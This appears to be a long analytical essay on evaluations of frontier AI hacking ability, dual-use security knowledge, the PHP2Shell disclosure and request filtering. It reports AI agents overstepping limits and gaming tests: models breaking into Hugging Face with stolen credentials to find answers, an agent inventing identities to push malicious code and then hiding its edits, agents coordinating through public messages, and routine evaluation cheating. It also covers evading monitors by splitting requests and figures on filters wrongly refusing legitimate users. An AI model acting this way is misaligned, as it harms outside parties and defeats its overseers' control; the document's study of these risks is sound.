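AISI asked the models to take administrative control of the research division's Windows systems and gave them no other guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes, however, that AISI thought the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

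GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The $168 is less than a third of what Forescout paid earlier in the year to adapt one exploit to one controller using older models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run also used about 29 times as many tokens as AISI allows in its time-horizon tests, so under that limit it would have ended long before it finished the task.

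Zorz reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. It weakens the argument, sometimes reassuring to defenders, that models only recombine attacks they have read about. The programs in the Monterrey intrusion did consist of publicly known techniques, but the intruder was using much older models.

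Press coverage focused on the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) compares that time with the five months AISI spent designing, building and securing the range. Thesis9 rightly objects that this compares building a test with passing it. Nobody has published how long human attackers would need. The five months are better evidence of how hard it has become to build tests that models can't soon pass. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer."

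### The conditions of the test

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models had their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get from them. Someone using the public version would need a jailbreak that kept working for hours, through a very large number of actions, without the developer's monitors stopping the account. That is harder than extracting one answer in a chat. These obstacles would not stop a thief who stole the model's parameters or an employee with access to an unrestricted copy.

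The network had no security staff and no automated response beyond the software on each computer. This may be the biggest difference between the test and a real attack. In the CISA exercise, staff isolated each of the first three compromised computers within 20 minutes, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked for 15 hours. An intruder active for that long gives defenders many chances to notice something, but only if someone is watching, and a small water utility may not be able to afford overnight monitoring.

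AISI also misconfigured the router, which let the models make their connections look as if they came from inside the network. They could then reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers, though they still had no account or password. AISI treats the results as if the attacker had already gained a foothold, and its next version of the range will test attacks with and without a foothold separately.

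None of AISI's published range results shows a model getting in from outside. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower give the attacker access on purpose, and Zero Energy gave it by mistake. Booz Allen's agents, which reached industrial controls in 16 minutes, also started from a compromised point at the edge of the network.

AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Those conditions made the attack easier, though many real organisations are no better protected.

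Other conditions probably made the task harder. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up or download tools. The network was small and had no cloud services, neglected old machines or real employees, any of which might have offered another way in. AISI did not try to find the best possible set-up, and it describes its results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

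GPT-6.2 Astra solved this network in all twelve runs, so it can reliably defeat it, but runs against a single network can't show how many others it would defeat. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The NCSC did think it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic security standards, though it thought defenders could probably detect such attacks. This assessment is reasonable, and it is worrying for utilities, many of which have had trouble with far less sophisticated intruders. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027.

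### Attacks on real products

A simulated network can be unrealistic in ways its builders don't notice. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, avoids some of this problem by using current commercial software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a set of 226 challenges called FrontierCyber. Irregular can verify whether a model has achieved the goal of each challenge, and none has a planted flaw. Some require the model to discover a new vulnerability, and others to exploit a known one in a realistic configuration.

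GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| FrontierCyber tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular assigned the tiers by predicting how difficult each challenge would be, and the predictions don't match the results very well. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Challenges that are hard for people may be easy for models, and vice versa. The overall rise from 34 to 86 doesn't depend on the tiers, so it is the safer figure.

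During the tests, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the product's maker doesn't yet know about. One, in a widely used database system, let an attacker who could reach the server run commands on it. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the barrier that normally contains malicious web pages, so an attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past that barrier. A flaw in an up-to-date phone let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the organisations concerned.

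The database flaw is evidence that a model can get into at least some systems on its own, because organisations sometimes leave such servers reachable from the internet. AISI's ranges did not show this. None of the three examples involved industrial equipment.

Irregular also tested models on long attack scenarios, where GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On shorter tasks that required evading detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%. Irregular doesn't explain why evasion lagged behind. If this result is typical, models improved most at the parts of an attack that AISI's ranges test and hardly at all at evading detection, which those ranges leave out. A network monitored by people may therefore have lost less of its protection than the Zero Energy result suggests.

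### How developers turn results into ratings

Developers use evidence like this to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's policy for doing so, its Preparedness Framework, has two levels for cyber capability. In the 2025 version, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It can do that by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. ("Hardened" means that someone has strengthened a system's security beyond its ordinary settings.)

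OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human guidance. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 1 September it designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the first model to get that rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in a browser component. Astra did far better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led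 tests, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

The browser result is stronger than Irregular's, because Astra also got past the barrier that Irregular had switched off. But Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets, which seems to conflict with a rating that requires success against hardened ones. Perhaps OpenAI and Irregular define "hardened" differently. They also ran different tests, and OpenAI's experts may have got better performance from the model. The first condition also required some judgement, because one browser and one operating system are rather few to count as "many" critical systems.

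AISI said in December that its Zero Energy results supported the Critical rating, and especially the second condition. I partly agree. The models had only a high-level goal, and they devised new techniques. However, they started with access to the internal network, so the attack did not quite run from beginning to end, and no one was defending the target. A developer can still reasonably apply the rating before it has proof on every point, because the model may have been in use for months by the time that proof exists.

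The other leading developers divide the risk differently. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a cyber level for models that help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. To apply this uplift threshold, testers have to estimate who would use the model and what damage they would do. The company also sets a lower alert threshold to give itself time to prepare. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had formal thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research, but listed cyber operations only as an area to investigate and monitor.

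The same model could therefore be at the top level of OpenAI's policy, above or below Google DeepMind's threshold depending on assumptions about attackers, and outside the formal levels of Anthropic's 2025 policy. Readers can learn a good deal from OpenAI's "Critical" rating about what a model did to browsers and office networks, but not whether it could open a gate at a dam, because neither of OpenAI's conditions requires a test on industrial equipment.

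Ratings also depend on evaluators having enough time to test. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that outside evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before its release and now sometimes get as little as five days. The median run of GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy takes nearly two days.

### When a test reaches real systems

All of these tests assume that the agent attacks only what the testers give it. In the summer of 2026, several agents didn't.

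OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, without being told to, while OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a test of exploit-writing. Axios reports that the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers, and that they used stolen credentials and further vulnerabilities to enter part of Hugging Face's live systems.

This incident provides evidence that AISI's ranges don't, because the models broke in from outside and the target was a working technology company. One success doesn't establish a success rate, and the models may have tried other things that failed. Still, it shows that the lack of a published test of breaking in from outside is no reason to assume models can't do it.

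After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring, and it held back certain larger training runs for longer. It also built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, adding decoy systems that a model could attack instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the decoys with the Hugging Face attack in mind, and a model might still take a kind of shortcut that nobody has thought to test.

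AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident of its own in the same month, during a comparison of two ranges in which seven models made a total of 122 runs. AISI had disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as an attacker would. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within about an hour.

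Agents acted against real people or organisations 19 times, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. We therefore can't infer from the nine runs how often Mythos 5 would start such behaviour on its own.

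In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used these identities to pressure a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person, not a technical barrier.

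AISI's set-up partly explains this behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it seem that the agent could solve the task only by going outside the intended limits. AISI had also never told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need that instruction. But some agents behaved the same way when they had everything required to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole cause.

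AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world, or how far they believed the scenario was fictional. That uncertainty matters for predicting a model's behaviour, but it would have made little difference to the maintainer. If an agent knew that the people were real, its training failed to stop it from deceiving them. If it thought they were fictional, then a model can do real damage while believing that it is only taking a test, and good intentions towards real people would not prevent it.

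The two incidents had different technical causes. OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that was supposed to be closed, while AISI's agents used a connection that AISI had left open. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also got into companies from internal environments that Anthropic believed were secure. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) adds that Google's and Meta's models reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. In most cases the models used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords, so a less capable model than Astra could also cause this kind of accident.

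Milder rule-breaking is common. AISI found that every model it tested sometimes cheated on its cyber evaluations. It defines cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Cheating makes scores harder to interpret. A model that steals the answer to an exploit-writing task hasn't shown that it can write the exploit, though the theft may be more alarming than an honest success.

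Whether a target is simulated therefore depends on the network the agent runs on, not on how the prompt describes it. A chat model that only writes about an imaginary dam doesn't touch a real system. An agent with internet access, given the same request, may go looking for missing details at a real manufacturer or utility that uses the same controllers, even if the user intends only a training exercise. Engineers who run such exercises need to block the agent's access to outside systems and to their own live equipment. Yu and colleagues reached the same conclusion after agents ignored written limits.

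AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it was resuming most of them, with tighter control of internet access and monitoring during each run (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). In November it tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy without internet access. This protected outsiders but denied the model tools and information that a real attacker would have, which probably lowered the estimate of what the model could do.

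## Dual use: why attack knowledge and defence knowledge overlap

AISI tests models' hacking ability so that governments and companies can prepare for attacks. It has to ask a model to break into a network, just as an attacker would. Knowledge or a tool is dual use if it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Export officials have long used the term for goods with civilian and military uses, such as machine tools that can shape parts for cars or missiles. Nearly everything has some harmful use, so being dual use is not enough reason to restrict something.

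In computer security, the overlap has three sources.

The same fact can be useful to both defenders and attackers. If a controller accepts commands from anyone who can reach it, the utility needs to know so that it can put a barrier in front of the controller. An intruder needs the same information to send commands, so it can't be described in a way that is useful only to the utility.

A defender often has to try exploiting a flaw to find out whether it matters. The resulting exploit would work just as well for an attacker.

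Sometimes an entire defensive operation is identical to an attack except for authorisation or intent. CISA's teams break into infrastructure organisations with permission, using the same methods as attackers. Someone watching only their screens couldn't tell whether they had permission.

### An engineer and an intruder ask the same question

Suppose an engineer at a water utility has a list of 200 weaknesses in the plant's control network and one two-day shutdown next spring, which is long enough to fix ten of them. The engineer asks a model which weaknesses matter most. A useful answer would rank them by how easily an outsider could reach them, how much control they would give, and what the equipment does. A modest flaw in a controller that measures out chlorine should be near the top if someone could reach it from the office network, while a more serious flaw in a display that can only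 be reached in person can wait.

An intruder in the office network wants the same ranking because their time is also limited, and they would rather not spend it on the display. If the model ranks the list well, the ten weaknesses the engineer should fix first are also the ten the intruder should try first, and a vaguer answer would be less useful to both of them.

The engineer already has the list and the network diagrams, while the intruder has to steal them or work them out. A detailed question therefore suggests that the asker is legitimate, but only weakly, because intruders do steal documents.

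Next, the engineer will probably ask how to fix a weakness without stopping the pumps, while the intruder will probably ask how to exploit it without setting off an alarm. But by then the model has already given the ranking. Engineers also have reason to ask how an intruder would avoid the alarms, because they need to know whether the alarms work.

A model that makes mistakes may help the intruder more than the engineer. If three of the top ten weaknesses it lists are wrong, the intruder can move on to the other seven, while the engineer has wasted part of the year's only shutdown and left three real dangers in place. But an intruder needs every step of a route to work unnoticed, and the utility needs to block only one. Which effect matters more depends on whether anyone is monitoring the network.

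### Attacks that researchers write to train detectors

*GridStratLLM* (Kellerer and Hagenmeyer, 2026) describes a system in which a language model plans attacks on an electricity grid and other programs carry them out. Recordings of real attacks on grids are scarce, so the system generates examples for training intrusion detection systems, the defensive tools that watch network traffic for signs of an attack.

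Sen, Pohl and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI-based Attacker Models for Enhancing Multi-Stage Cyberattack Simulations in Smart Grids* that grid data is scarce partly because operators keep it private for security. Keeping the data from attackers also keeps it from people who could use it to build better alarms. Sen and colleagues simulated a grid instead and tried using language models to generate attacks, but the models that ran on consumer hardware in 2024 were unreliable.

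Kellerer and Hagenmeyer used better models and a laboratory where real industrial controllers ran simulated solar, wind and battery plants. For each attack, their system chose an unsafe condition at random, and the model could look up recent readings and its own earlier plans before submitting a new one. Software checked whether each plan was executable, and 54% passed the first time. The attack programs then altered data travelling between the plants and the control centre. The researchers recorded 436 attacks, 212 of which were coordinated, meaning they involved more than one attack program.

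They also ran two network monitoring tools. The commercial one detected 33% of the attackers' connections on average and the open-source one 30%, so a utility that relied on either would have missed about two thirds of them. This result is useful to both utilities and attackers.

The attacks' success rates ranged from 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 85% in the better of two runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but these figures are hard to interpret. Another language model judged success from a few seconds of sensor data, based on whether at least one signal seemed altered. An attack could therefore count as a success without making any plant unsafe, and a change too subtle for the judge to notice would have counted as a failure.

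The researchers also assumed that the attacker was already inside the network, and gave the model an expert's description of the equipment and signals, equivalent to the water engineer's documents. The model could use up to five attack programs at once, but only one plan used more than two. The experiment is therefore little evidence that models can coordinate an attack across many targets, which GovAI identifies as the main constraint on a catastrophic grid attack. However, the laboratory had only three plants, so the plans had little need for such coordination.

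Kellerer and Hagenmeyer published both the recordings and the software that produced them. The recordings are much more useful to defenders than to attackers, because defenders can train a detector on them directly. The software helps the two sides more equally. Other researchers can use it to check the results or make recordings for different equipment, but it also saves work for an attacker who already has the access and expert knowledge it requires. Researchers in this position could publish only the recordings, though this would make their work harder to reproduce.

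### Why defenders want a working exploit

Defence is harder to separate from attack because defenders need to know more than where a flaw might be. AISI found this when it looked for weaknesses in its own systems.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a staging copy of its research platform, a test version with no real users or data. AISI assumed the attacker had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data. It tried three methods. In the simplest, a model read the source code and reported problems. In the other two, the model acted on the running system, either alone or with a security researcher who approved each action.

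Reading the code produced the most reports of "high" or "critical" problems, but many were less serious than the model's ratings, and some weren't exploitable at all. Others were compromises the engineers had made on purpose. Only experienced engineers could sort the reports, so reading the code took the most human time, even though it was the easiest method to start.

Both methods that let the model act found the same serious problem, a five-step route by which an ordinary user could access other users' work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the route for less than £150 in fees, and the whole project cost less than £1,000, not counting the engineers' time. AISI has since fixed the problem.

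If the models had described suspected flaws but refused to test them, AISI would have had only the noisiest of its three methods. It also couldn't have tested its alerting systems. In the actual test, a basic commercial system flagged none of the agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials.

A small utility would find this harder to copy. AISI has engineers who know the platform well enough to tell real findings from false ones. A utility without such people could get a long list of alarming reports and have no good way to tell which are real. This is another reason to want a model that can test its own findings.

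Over two years, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, learned the value of proving that a flaw can be exploited. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a foundation contractor noticed signs of a memory problem in 2024 while fixing something else. People suspected that an attacker could exploit it, but nobody found a way. Every possible repair had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs, and the security team couldn't agree on one. The work stalled and restarted for months.

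On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported that an outsider could use the same underlying problem to run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and fixing it became the Foundation's top priority. With proof, the security team could no longer treat the problem as theoretical. The lack of proof wasn't the only cause of the delay, since the Foundation blames the team's decision process and lack of resources.

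Proof also helps maintainers cope with the volume of reports, which AI has greatly increased. Between July and October the PHP team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Daubois (2026) says in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team gives no verdict on a report until a member has tried to reproduce the flaw. If a maintainer asks a model to help reproduce a flaw, the model has to help make an attack work.

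Developers measure defensive products in the same way, using tests whose scores would also interest an attacker choosing a model. In June, OpenAI released an updated model for verified defenders. SecurityWeek reports that it scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for the standard GPT-5.5.

### The race to patch PHP

Calif found the PHP flaw during an audit that OpenAI funded. The audit was part of a programme in which security engineers check findings before passing them to maintainers and then help write the repairs, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Google's Wiz team later found the flaws independently with the same model and Gemini 4 Argon. Calif said that it had used only generally available models and no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered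 more than the model.

Three groups reported the same underlying problem within two weeks, after it had been in the code for more than a decade. They were probably using similar models to search similar places, but attackers could have done the same. Keeping a flaw secret gives defenders less time when several people are likely to find it around the same time.

The maintainers spent the following weeks on a fix, shared it privately with the largest web hosts, and planned to release it publicly on 22 October. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) describes how news of the flaws leaked two days early. Their catalogue numbers began circulating online with an exaggerated severity score but no technical details. About five hours later, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and others copied it before Calif deleted it. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day,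 to 21 October, while the European Union's cyber agency and Britain's NCSC advised organisations to take systems offline.

Even the catalogue numbers were useful to attackers, because they showed that PHP was worth searching for flaws. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Similarly, maintainers can't publish a fix for a widely used program without showing attackers where to look, because anyone can compare the old code with the new.

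Some attackers didn't need the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, Whittaker (2026) thinks that some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Calif reported the flaws 67 days before the first known attempt, but the maintainers needed 71 days to release a fix.

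The mass attacks that many people feared had not happened by late October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses by 26 October. A researcher recorded 35 successes against deliberately vulnerable decoy servers. Three days later, Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reported that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another company, Dream, said that a suspected Chinese attacker had compromised servers affiliated with the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes that attacker's exploit as AI-assisted, which would mean that both sides used AI on the same flaws.

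In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known victims doesn't settle this, because the precautions may have kept it small. Whittaker attributes the low number to the private sharing of fixes and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws, and adds that defenders might not be so lucky next time.

The difficulty of building an exploit protected servers only briefly. SC Media UK reports that within days Trail of Bits, a security firm that works with OpenAI on the audits, had built one that its chief executive described as reliable on ordinary server configurations. The firm didn't release it, but other skilled teams could presumably build one too, and many servers still run old versions of PHP. In November the maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire,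 2026) reports that one of them came from an incomplete repair of the October flaws.

### Could a developer draw a line anyway?

Despite this overlap, there is still a case for drawing a line, because some kinds of help are much more useful to attackers than others. Explaining a flaw, for example, has more defensive use than writing a program to destroy a turbine. The table roughly ranks kinds of help, from those most equally useful to attackers and defenders to the most offensive.

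| Kind of help | Who needs it for defence | How far it leans towards offence |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a flaw | Almost anyone who writes or runs software | Hardly at all |
| Proving that someone can exploit it | Maintainers, testers, and operators deciding what to fix | Somewhat |
| Evading detection | Authorised attack teams and people who build detectors | Considerably |
| Choosing victims | Agencies that warn the owners of exposed systems | Strongly |
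| Causing destruction | A few laboratories | Very strongly |

Even the last kind has some defensive use. In 2007 the US government's Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by computer to show that a cyberattack could cause physical damage. One such demonstration could inform a whole industry, and most utilities never need to wreck a pump. But an engineer needs to know which settings would burst a water main, so that the control system can block them. A model can give the engineer those limits without writing a program that exceeds them, although an intruder could use the limits too.

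Research into possible targets also varies in how much it helps defenders. A government agency may look for exposed controllers to warn their owners, but a list of the utilities least able to respond to an attack, or most likely to pay a ransom, has far fewer legitimate uses.

The ranking reflects how much defenders need each kind of help. It's less useful for identifying attackers. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one asker in 100,000 intends an attack, and that attackers are 50 times as likely as other people to ask for help with evading detection. Among those who ask for that help, about one in 2,000 would be an attacker:

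50 / (50 + 99,999) ≈ 1 / 2,000

If a developer refuses such requests, almost all the users it turns away will therefore be legitimate. Refusing may still be the right policy if most of them can manage without the answer and the one attacker could do great damage.

A bigger difficulty is that the ranking applies to whole tasks, while a model often receives a task in pieces. Che, Poveda and colleagues found in *Script Kiddie Uplift* that models from mid-2025 rarely refused harmful tasks presented as a series of ordinary steps. Most of the work in a destructive attack is ordinary programming and network administration, which would be in the top row of the table or not in it at all. A developer can still use the ranking to decide which finished products to worry about, but a safeguard that applies it to one message at a time will miss many of them.

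Safeguards are most likely to block the steps that make an attack recognisable, such as the exploit itself, and honest testers have little reason to disguise those steps. A developer who tightens the rules on single messages may therefore stop a larger share of honest testers than of attackers who know to split their requests across several messages.

### Biology and export controls

The line is easier to draw in biology because fewer legitimate users need the dangerous step. Many students need to learn how viruses infect cells, but hardly anyone needs to make a particular virus spread more easily between people. Fewer than 300 organisations in the United States hold a federal registration to work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. ISC2, which certifies security professionals, estimated in 2024 that about 5.5 million people worldwide worked in cybersecurity. The first figure counts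 organisations rather than people, but a rule requiring special permission would clearly burden far more people in computer security.

Most biologists can also do their jobs without creating a threat. A doctor can treat a disease without making it worse, but PHP's maintainers have to make a reported attack work to judge the report.

Repairs also take longer in biology than in software. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute. An attacker who learns of a weakness in human immunity may be able to use it long before doctors can respond. This strengthens the case for keeping such weaknesses secret, because defenders gain less from knowing about them early.

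In operational technology, as in the rest of computer security, many people have good reason to ask about flaws, including engineers, equipment makers and outside contractors. But the flaws are slow to fix, as they are in biology. Keeping a controller's flaws secret is therefore more useful than keeping a browser's flaws secret, although many people still need to know about them.

Governments have tried to write a general rule for attack software. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some 40 countries that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, added controls related to "intrusion software", largely because companies were selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. It defined this software by what it did, such as evading monitoring or defeating protections in order to extract data or run outside instructions. The controls covered systems for producing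 and operating intrusion software and technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

Even this narrower rule covered too much. When a researcher explains to a foreign company how to exploit a flaw in its product, the explanation can count as technology for developing intrusion software. After the US government proposed its version of the rule in 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands, or even tens of thousands, of export licences for ordinary security work.

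In December 2017 the member countries exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. The disclosure exemption applies only if the recipient is responsible for fixing the flaw or coordinating the repair. The negotiators had first defined the technology by what it did, and had to add conditions about who was receiving it and why.

Under the final export rules, a company that sells a finished intrusion system to a foreign government can still need a licence, while a researcher who reports a flaw to the company that can fix it does not need one. Officials can check who is receiving the technology because an exporter usually has a known customer and a contract. AI developers know much less about most of their users, and would have to find out more before they could apply a similar exemption.

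### Who gains more, and when

Even if attackers and defenders can use the same knowledge, they may not gain equally from it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks defenders have a temporary advantage. In *The Defender's Window*, he argues that the attack on Hugging Face previewed what typical attackers will be able to do within months, so organisations should strengthen their security now. OpenAI sells access to the models it recommends for this, but the advice is sensible regardless.

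Defenders have some advantages. They can read their own source code and network diagrams, and can search them openly for flaws. A developer who fixes a flaw in a shared program protects everyone who installs the update, while an attacker has to break into each organisation separately.

Those advantages depend on defenders fixing the flaws they find, and human capacity still limits how fast they can do that. The PHP Foundation uses AI to check reports and to group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. Whittaker notes that reports to the Foundation are increasing while its number of contributors stays about the same. If AI speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them, defenders can end up with more known, unfixed flaws than they started with.

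Slow installation of repairs makes this worse, because an organisation is exposed from the day attackers have a working exploit until the day it installs the repair. If attackers need 10 days to build an exploit after a flaw becomes public, and an office needs 14 days to install the repair, the office is exposed for four days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the office is exposed for 13 days unless it also installs repairs faster.

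Faster attackers make little difference to a plant that can install repairs only during one shutdown a year. If flaws become public at random times, the average wait for the next shutdown is about 182 days, so the same change in the attackers' speed lengthens the average exposure only from about 172 days to 181.

What hurts the plant is the number of flaws. On average, the number of known but unrepaired flaws at any moment is

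open flaws = flaws published per year × average wait in years

If researchers publish four relevant flaws a year and a plant takes six months on average to patch each one, the plant has about two unpatched flaws at any time. If AI helps researchers publish 12 a year instead, it has about six. Defenders who search industrial equipment for flaws can therefore make a plant less safe for a while, even if they report every flaw responsibly and the manufacturer fixes it immediately. If AI also lets more attackers write exploits, more of those flaws will be usable in attacks.

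Defenders still have good reason to search for flaws, since attackers can search too, and a utility can't protect itself against flaws it doesn't know about. When defenders find a flaw in industrial equipment, it helps to tell operators how to block access to it while they wait for a shutdown to fix it. Early warnings would also help if they reached the right people. In the PHP case, the early repairs went to the companies that run the most servers, which makes sense for the web but would do little for a small waterworks.

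In the longer run, defenders may gain most from getting rid of whole classes of flaws. One way is formal verification, in which someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property and a computer checks it. The proof holds for every input it covers, whereas testing shows only that the program behaved properly on the inputs tried. Verification has traditionally been extremely slow. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. If AI models can take over much of that work, defenders could verify far more software.

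A finished proof is among the least dual-use kinds of knowledge in computer security. If it shows that an attacker can't cause a certain kind of error, the attacker learns mainly to look elsewhere. Writing the proof is more dual-use, because a failed attempt can reveal a bug. A defender would fix the bug and try the proof again, but an attacker could use the same method to look for bugs in software that nobody has fixed.

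A proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to state. The PHP flaws were memory errors, so a guarantee against such errors would be valuable. But that guarantee is much harder to prove for a large, old system that thousands of other programs depend on than for a small library.

Many weaknesses in dams and waterworks aren't programming errors. The intruder at Monterrey tried to guess a password, and the group that US agencies link to Iran used controllers that accepted connections from the internet. A controller that accepts commands from anyone on its network may be working as its manufacturer intended, and a proof that its software is free of memory errors wouldn't stop it from accepting them. The utility would still have to restrict access to the controller or replace it, which could take years.

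## Withholding by request, by user and by release

Until utilities finish that work, AI developers can try to keep the most dangerous help away from people who would misuse it. A developer can judge each request, but it has to infer the request's purpose from text. It can decide which users to trust, but it needs to know who they are and which systems they have permission to test. It can also delay or restrict the release of a whole model, which requires knowing what the model adds to what people can already get and how long defenders need to prepare.

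### Judging the request

In a hypothetical example, users send a model a million requests about computer security, 100 of them malicious. A filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest.

| | Total | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Legitimate requests | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The filter blocks about 101 legitimate requests for every malicious one because malicious requests are so rare. For half of its blocks to be correct, it could wrongly block only about one legitimate request in 10,000, a hundredth of its current rate.

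Blocking 9,999 legitimate requests may still be worthwhile if most of the senders lose a few minutes and one of the attackers would have flooded a town. But the same people use these models every day, so the chance of an error adds up. If errors were independent, someone who sent 100 legitimate requests would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful refusal, and an attacker who tried 69 wordings would have an even chance of getting one through. Real errors aren't independent, and a developer that monitors accounts may notice the attacker long before the 69th attempt. But a filter that checks each message separately gives an advantage to people who keep trying.

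Developers also choose how cautious to make a filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous cyber content. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should then reach only the harmless material in the margin. Legitimate users lose some of Fable 5's help, but a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests that the classifiers block.

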